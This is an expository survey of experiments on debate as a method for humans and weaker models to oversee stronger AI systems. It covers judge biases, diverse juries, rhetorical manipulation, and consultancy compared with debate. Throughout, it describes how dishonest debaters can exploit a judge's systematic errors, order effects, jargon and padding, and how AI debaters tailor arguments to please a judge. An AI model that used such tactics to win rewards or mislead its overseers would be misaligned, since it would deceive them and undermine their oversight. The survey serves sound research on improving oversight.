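A single kind of error can be enough for a debater to win with a false claim, because the debater who builds an argument also chooses where to put the flaw. Suppose a judge reliably mistakes correlation for causation but otherwise reasons well. Alice falsely claims that a new training method makes AI models more honest. She correctly says that models trained with the method lie less often and that the tests of their honesty were sound. She then says that the method must have caused the improvement, which is false because the developers used it only on their newest models, which would have lied less anyway. Bob finds the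 false step, but the judge accepts it. Bob gains nothing by attacking the other two steps, because they are true.

A dishonest Bob can exploit a judge who wrongly rejects some kind of claim. If every step of an honest argument must hold, Bob needs only one step of that kind to defeat it, just as he needed only one misjudged position in the three-move game.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries, because judges who differ may make different systematic errors, which a majority vote can correct. They leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, how to use their stated confidence, and whether to combine people with AI models. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias that most jurors share. Choosing AI models from different families may not prevent this, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that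 such models still made related errors when they shared a prompt.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury judge accurately both on average and on the worst claims a debater could bring. Carro and colleagues ran a first test of such juries, but their debaters argued fixed statements and could not search for the worst claims.

The two standards can give very different results. Suppose three jurors each misjudge 100 of the 10,000 questions, and their errors are unrelated. On average, the majority will misjudge about three questions. Majority voting therefore lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, but a debater who finds one of those questions can still win with it every time.

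A diverse jury could also reduce the number of answers Bob needs to void under Irving's overwriting rule. If the majority misjudges only three questions, he needs to void three answers instead of 100. If any one support is enough to prove a claim, the claim then needs seven separate supports to be certain of surviving, instead of 201. If all three jurors misjudge the same 100 questions, Bob still needs all 100 voids.

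## Experiments with human judges

Irving's overwriting rule and the proposal for diverse juries both depend on how often people misjudge debates and on what misleads them. Researchers study this by asking people questions that they find hard but that have known answers. The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, judges cannot know the answers from elsewhere.

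### Early results and the information gap

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to support each argument with quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with access to the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations, so adding the arguments did not help.

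One possible reason was that the writers never replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies judges could search the story themselves, so a debate helped only if it was more useful than spending the same time reading.

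*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues at New York University, introduced an information gap in which the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Most of the debaters belonged to the university's debate team, and software highlighted their quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

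Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, they were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one.

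Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates that judges got wrong. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%. The dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29%, and rhetoric or style had swayed the judge in 8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a mistake could have several causes, and they are rough because there were only about two dozen mistakes. They suggest that better debaters would fix some errors but not all.

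A judge's score in this experiment was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who extends twice scores −0.25 after giving the right answer 90%, but −4.42 after giving it only 5%. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. Consultancy judges were right three-quarters of the time, but they would have scored better by stopping at once with 50%, because extra rounds and confident mistakes lowered their scores so much. If training rewards depend on the judge's confidence, confident mistakes also give a dishonest debater the largest rewards.

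In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped when the debaters were AIs. They kept the information gap and the verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the one most likely to persuade. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

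Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were, with AI models as the judges. Greater persuasiveness raised the judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. It helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a passage in the story could settle each question, and the honest debater could always show it to the judge.

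Khan and colleagues also selected their human judges. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on the quality of their explanations and how well they agreed with one another. This method avoids using the correct answers to pick judges, but it can preserve a bias that most of them share.

Neither of the successful experiments tested whether debate can overcome a judge's prior belief. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. They listed strong opinions and confirmation bias among the conditions they had not tested.

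### Judges with opinions about the subject

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in a debate, and one copy argued a randomly assigned side in a consultancy. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the debate or consultancy.

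| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

In the consultancies, a single adviser often changed the judge's mind, especially when arguing for the right answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

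Debate was less effective against confident mistakes. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence changed it after a debate, but only 33.3% of those with high confidence did. Judges also remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than always reporting 50%.

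This was a weaker test of prior beliefs than the recruitment suggests. Before the debates, sceptics were right about 62% of the claims and mainstream judges about 64%, so a person's general view of the pandemic had little to do with whether they were wrong about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes in masks can still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Judges also averaged about nine debates each, so what they learned in one could have influenced their judgment in the next.

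Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same claims while playing the part of each participant, given the person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These personas were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% after a debate when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. But after a debate, a persona gave the same verdict as the person it imitated only 66% of the time. Two judges who are right 70% and 78.5% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time, so the personas reproduced little of what made each person err. UK AISI's safety case has an AI model imitate human judges in most debates, and a persona of this kind would not match people's verdicts closely enough to do that.

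### Judges chosen to start out wrong

Carro and colleagues linked the prior belief more closely to the question. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific or technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each pair, a false general belief about the subject made the false statement more plausible. About half of the judges in each condition held that belief. Each judged only one session, so earlier debates could not affect the result. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no private source to quote from but knew more about the subject than the judge.

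Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while accuracy with consultancy stayed at about half. The debate figures are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. The rise is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled.

The final figure of 57.6% is much less impressive, because in a sample of 92 it has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction. It is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from chance, or clearly higher than the 48.8% that judges reached after a consultancy. The low starting point may have been partly due to chance, since the consultancy group had the same mix of beliefs and started at 51.3%. If judges had guessed at random both before and after the debate, a group that happened to start low would on average have risen to 50% without learning anything.

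It is also unclear from the 57.6% accuracy whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. If every question has a 57.6% chance of getting a correct verdict, the majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 94% of the time. If instead people reliably get 42.4% of the questions wrong, adding judges would not help, and training would reward the false side on those questions. The experiment had roughly one judge for each pair of statements, so it could not distinguish these cases. Some apparent errors might also be mistakes in the answer key, since Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them.

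Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, the debate changed people's general belief and not just their answer to one question.

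Judges were more often right when they were confident. Among everyone who judged a debate on the same statement, including people who later discussed it in a panel, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among verdicts held with at least 75% confidence, 74.0% were right. Developers could therefore discard less confident verdicts, but this filter would fail against a debater who had learned to make judges confident in a falsehood.

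### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models and found no consistent benefit. In this part of the experiment, they did not instruct the models to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
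| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The only statistically significant changes among the AI judges in the table were the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. The AI judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues could not have seen the story, and they started near chance and improved a great deal.

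The researchers then instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs instead rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

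The table also shows that someone who asked almost any of these models the question and accepted its answer would have been right far more often than people were after a debate. Trusting a model this way is only safe if the model is honest, and the judge is supposed to find out whether it is.

### Judges who trust the system they are checking

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. If the system is usually right, the judge may assume it is right this time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

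Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people who knew the system's answer before they checked it. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Next, they spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

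GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer would also have been right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it, although each did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were not simply ignoring the evidence. Their written explanations suggest that many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as a reason to believe it, although a non-expert with 20 minutes will often find nothing. The guidance did not help much with this. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

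In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help them answer similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Others also read one argument for each possible answer, as in a debate without replies, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, so their results do not show that a full debate would fail in the same way.

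The usual comparison with consultancy is a weak test, because a judge who always trusts the consultant scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. A real system would usually give the answer it considers right. An AI that does this is called an open consultant, and a judge who always believes it will be as accurate as the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges with a frontier model as an open consultant.

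The problem gets worse as systems improve. Someone who answers the questions they know and accepts the system's answer to the rest can outperform both an unaided person and the system alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on factual questions, in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both. Participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly, and those who exchanged none did best. This would be expected if people were mostly relying on their own knowledge or accepting the model's answer, rather than questioning it to catch errors. A person who works this way provides no check on the system's answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, which are the ones that need oversight.

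The same bias could give one side of a debate an advantage if the judge can tell that the developers' main system favours that side. This would be a particular problem when the question is whether the system is safe, because a judge who has seen it do excellent work on everything else may already expect it to be safe.

### The same rhetoric on either side

A debate has to withstand deliberate manipulation as well as judges' prior beliefs. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. For each of four detective stories, they produced one plain debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, one side used one of four devices (anchoring, fallacies, jargon or extra length). The side accusing the real culprit used each device in two versions, and the side accusing an innocent suspect used it in two others.

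They then fitted a model of how often judges choose side A:

P(A) = σ(α + βX), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

X is +1 if side A uses a device, −1 if side B does, and 0 if neither does. The number α sets how often judges choose A in a plain debate, and β measures how far a device moves them towards the side that uses it. The sign of X depends on which side uses the device, not on which side is right, so β separates the device's influence from the effect of the truth. The average shift is Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

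If judges choose each side half of the time in plain debates, α is 0 and the measured shift of 8.6 points corresponds to a β of about 0.347. Judges choose side A 58.6% of the time when A uses a device and 41.4% when B does, and the shift is half the difference between these figures.

An accuracy score could have missed the effect completely, because a device raises accuracy when the true side uses it and lowers accuracy when the false side does. If each side uses it in half of the debates, the two changes roughly cancel, and the judges look as accurate as they would without the manipulation.

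The four devices had a statistically significant effect when pooled (p = .002), but the study does not show which of them work. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant alone. The estimates were close enough that all four devices could have the same effect.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed an AI judge, an average piece of jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But a debater in training would search much harder for phrases that work and test them on the judge who sets its reward.

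Another limitation of the experiment favours the manipulator. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent answered the original case and never pointed out the new fallacy or the needless jargon. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to manipulation that nobody exposes, whereas debate relies on an opponent to expose it.

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had seen bias and on which side. Only about 30% (88 people) correctly identified the rewritten side without help. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants (p = .014). Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but the question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

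Speaking order may have mattered as much as rhetoric. Judges were correct 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the time when not telling the truth. The first speaker's advantage is 11 points on the scale used for rhetoric, although differences between the stories may explain part of it. The rewritten side won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

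Averaged over the two speaking orders, accuracy was about 52%, far below the 84% and 88% in the successful QuALITY experiments. The judges had not read the story in either case, but the detective debates were harder to settle. Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious, and much of the evidence could fit either account, so a single quotation would rarely decide the matter. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity. People who focus on physical evidence may be better judges anyway, so telling everyone to focus on it might not help as much.

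### How accuracy can rise while manipulation pays

Debate can correct people's prior beliefs and still reward manipulation. Accuracy depends on how often the true side wins across all debates, and that rate can be high even if a debater wins more often by manipulating than by arguing plainly.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 41% of the time before hearing any arguments and 58% of the time after a plain debate. The table shows how often a judge like these would be right if both debaters had a device as strong as those that Liu and colleagues tested, assuming that two devices of equal strength cancel out.

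| | False side argues plainly | False side uses the device |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 58% | 49% |
| True side uses the device | 66% | 58% |

Each debater wins eight or nine more debates in a hundred by using the device, whether or not the other does too, so training would teach both to use it. The judge would still be right 58% of the time. Developers who tracked only accuracy would see that debate had corrected many mistaken beliefs, but would miss that both debaters had learned to manipulate.

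Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate, so we can only assume that the two devices are equally strong. If the device works only for the false side, accuracy falls to 49%. Fallacies might help only the false side, because someone with a sound argument has less need of them.

Even if the devices cancel out during training, the habit of using them can do harm later. If the trained system answers without a debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, no opponent would be there to counter the manipulation it had learned. This resembles consultancy, in which people who had correct answers about COVID-19 abandoned them half of the time when the adviser argued against them.

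An opponent who exposes the device could change these incentives. An experiment could test this by having one side use a device and the other point it out, then estimating β again. If β fell to zero, the device would no longer help. If judges punished the side that used the device, β would become negative and training would discourage manipulation.

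## Experiments with AI models as judges

Most experiments on debate use an AI model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters, mainly because AI judges are cheaper and faster than human ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested several protocols on nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million calls to language models. In contrast, Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates working with people.

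Training requires even more verdicts, and quickly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that people usually label a system's answers in advance. By the time developers use the labels, training has changed the system, and the labels apply to an older version's answers. A model can judge each new answer immediately, so large training runs use model judges.

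A model can stand in for a supervisor who is less able than the system being supervised, because researchers can choose one that fails at tasks the debaters can do. It can also read the same debate twice, in different orders, without remembering the first reading. But it is poor at reproducing a particular person's beliefs and mistakes, as the COVID-19 experiment with GPT-4o personas and the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues with well-informed models showed.

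Kenton and colleagues also suspected that model judges could be better practised. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for a model. Some of the weak results below might improve if developers trained models to judge. When a model judge sets the rewards in training, however, it no longer stands in for a human judge, and its own biases directly affect the training.

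### Debate with and without an information gap

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate helps a judge that lacks ability, not just one that lacks information. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three others. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These models are now long out of date, but later experiments still use similar comparisons.

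Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy with assigned answers is easy to beat, so the researchers also had each judge answer the questions alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

Without an information gap, the results were mixed:

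| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain because it was as capable as the debaters. The other two judges were closest to a person supervising a stronger system, and debate helped them a little or not at all.

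The researchers also looked separately at sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given on its own. On the tasks without an information gap, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater opposed the answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. If 84 answers are right and 16 are wrong, a judge that rejects eight of each is no more accurate than one that accepts them all.

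In training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces faulty reasoning rather than just withholding a reward. Debate may therefore give better rewards even when it leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, if it leads the judge to accept fewer wrong answers.

### When a critic helps the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues asked what determines whether debate helps. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree and argued for its decision. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer, which acted as an open consultant, defending its own answer.

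The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Programs and grids can be checked automatically, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct.

They measured judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

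| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
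| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but it remained significant. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap for this pair, so the benefit did not come only from using more computation.

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same.

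One difference was that in the successful pairings, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could after seeing the solution alone. All the debaters, including those in the two unsuccessful pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was barely better at checking than the judge, so even a judge that followed the critic perfectly would have learned little.

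The judge also had to check the critic's claims. If a critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with that input, or it can merely note that the critic disagrees with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in 91% to 100% of the debates they reviewed. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. The critic's presence seems to have made these judges more likely to summarise the disagreement instead of checking the solution.

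This evidence cannot show which condition matters more, because both held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two. More capable models and different tasks could also explain part of the pattern. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis supported by five pairings. It at least suggests that, before using debate, developers could measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, then read the judge's explanations to see whether it checks the criticism.

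Kenton and colleagues found that asking their judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own. Telling a judge to reason for itself is not enough, because it has to be able to do the particular check the critic suggests, even if it could not have found the error unaided.

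### Why one critique was nearly enough

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge in the successful pairings. The judge reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one.

Further argument could add little because the critic's first message already contained most of what the judge could use. On a programming problem, the critic might give an input on which the program fails. Once the judge has confirmed the failure, nothing the proposer says can make the program correct. Judges who saw the opening critique also classified answers nearly as well as the critic itself, scoring within three points of it.

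Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper procedure for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises once, and a third judges. But the critic models they tested could agree with a correct solution and had not been trained to win. If a critic learned to invent plausible flaws, the answering model's reply might matter much more. Many questions also have nothing like a failing input, so a judge may need several exchanges to find a claim it can check.

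### Stronger advocates before model judges

Legal arguments can test AI judges on questions whose answers can't be quickly checked. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They measured how much the AI judge's verdict depended on which model had argued each side. They could not measure accuracy because such cases have no agreed right answer.

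Four models of different persuasive ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers paired the arguments at random and showed them to 20 judges, counting a model run at two reasoning levels as two judges. A strong advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so each advocate would win about half the time if the choice of advocate didn't affect the verdict.

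Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for two advocates as |m₁ − m₂|/2n, where m₁ and m₂ are their numbers of wins and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25, the amount by which the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds one half. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

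Some of that influence may be legitimate, because a better advocate can raise a legal point that the judge would otherwise have missed. To test this, the researchers had two copies of a model argue against each other and gave one of them a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. So the content of the arguments mattered, but the test does not show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from it.

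Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently placed it. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a poor standard for deciding whether the model judges were wrong. The ratings do suggest that the model judges responded to something these two readers did not value.

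Debate can avoid part of this problem by having the same model argue both sides, as Irving and colleagues proposed. But one answer may still be easier to defend than the other, and a judge that rewards good advocacy will favour that answer even if it is false.

### Order, length, authorship and agreement

Suttle and Lillis also showed the judges the same pairs of arguments by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in reverse order. Reversing the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Based on the published p-values, seven judges had a statistically significant lean towards one position, though Suttle and Lillis count eight in their text. Two of the seven favoured the first party and five the second.

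Speaking second can bring a larger advantage in a live debate, because the second speaker can answer the first and has the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, where four models debated one another on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In five of the six match-ups, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates. The researchers recommend no particular correction, but simultaneous debate removes this advantage because neither side sees the other's current speech before giving its own.

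Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. This is compatible with an advantage for the second speaker, because they measured accuracy and put the right answer first or second at random, so the advantage would favor the right answer about as often as the wrong one. The direction of the advantage also varies between judges, since the first speaker won more often in the detective debates that Liu and colleagues showed to people.

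The legal experiment measures the effect of length only indirectly, because Suttle and Lillis counted separate arguments, not words. The side with more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time before the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% before Gemini 3 Pro. One advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, typically made more arguments than the others, so these figures may partly reflect how each judge responded to Claude's style. A debater that learned to add arguments for one judge could lose by doing the same before another.

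A model's preference for its own output is harder to separate from a fair assessment of quality. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. They suspected that the judges favoured their own family of models but did not test this, and GPT-3.5 may simply have debated badly. In the legal experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o came last even though several of the judges were also OpenAI models, so any family preference was too weak to outweigh whatever made its arguments unpersuasive.

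Model judges can also defer to the person they are talking to. Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the argument, it changed its decision 11% of the time. When it saw its earlier decision followed by the argument from a user, it changed 55% of the time. All four Claude set-ups changed more often in the second condition, while GPT-5.1 changed less often. In a debate, the two advocates want opposite verdicts, so the judge cannot defer to both.

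### Debaters who guess what the judge believes

Debaters can try to exploit this kind of agreement before the debate begins. Carro and colleagues asked each debater the questions several times to find its consistent answers. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the debater choose which side to argue. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models abandoned their original answers much more often with a description of the judge than without one (p < .0001).

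The description was false, because the judge that decided the debate had no persona and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows what debaters will do to please a judge, but not that the judge rewarded them for it. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their original answers, yet a separate model rated their arguments against those answers as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Developers who reward arguments for how well written they look might therefore encourage models to argue for claims the models would otherwise reject.

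In the original form of debate, both debaters could choose the answer they expect the judge to believe, and then neither would argue against it. Carro and colleagues avoided this by assigning the opposing answer to the second debater.

The judge in this experiment may also have favored certain answers from the start. Over 12 sequential debates on the same question, it chose its more frequent answer 86% of the time on average, whoever was debating. A judge guessing at random would average about 61%. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. But some answers may have been easier to defend, for example on the question of whether a personal trainer should lie about qualifications.

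### Letting the advisers settle the disagreement

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts could try to reach agreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions to which two advisers had given different answers, one of them correct. In the debates, each adviser defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the advisers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer.

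Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after a debate. Choosing one of the two advisers at random would have given 50%, so on average these debates did not help. Judges who read two separate cases, with no exchange between the advisers, were right 57.0% of the time.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two arguments, while weaker ones cannot follow it. They could not repeat this comparison with their other pair of advisers because the judges there were too similar in ability.

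Cooperation helps a weak judge mainly by leaving it little to decide. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on the advisers. A judge that always trusted the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with cooperation, though a weak judge might not know which adviser to trust. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer, and judges were right less than 40% of the time.

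Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are competent and follow instructions honestly. They say debate and cooperation are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. But cooperation may be more vulnerable, because if the dishonest adviser persuades the other one, nobody is left to object.

### Telling weakness from bias

A judge too weak to tell which side is right can look as hard to persuade as one that follows a bias. In the legal experiment, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates, but it changed its decision 82% of the time when it heard an argument for only one side, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the weaker model could not tell which of two competing arguments was better, so its verdicts were closer to random.

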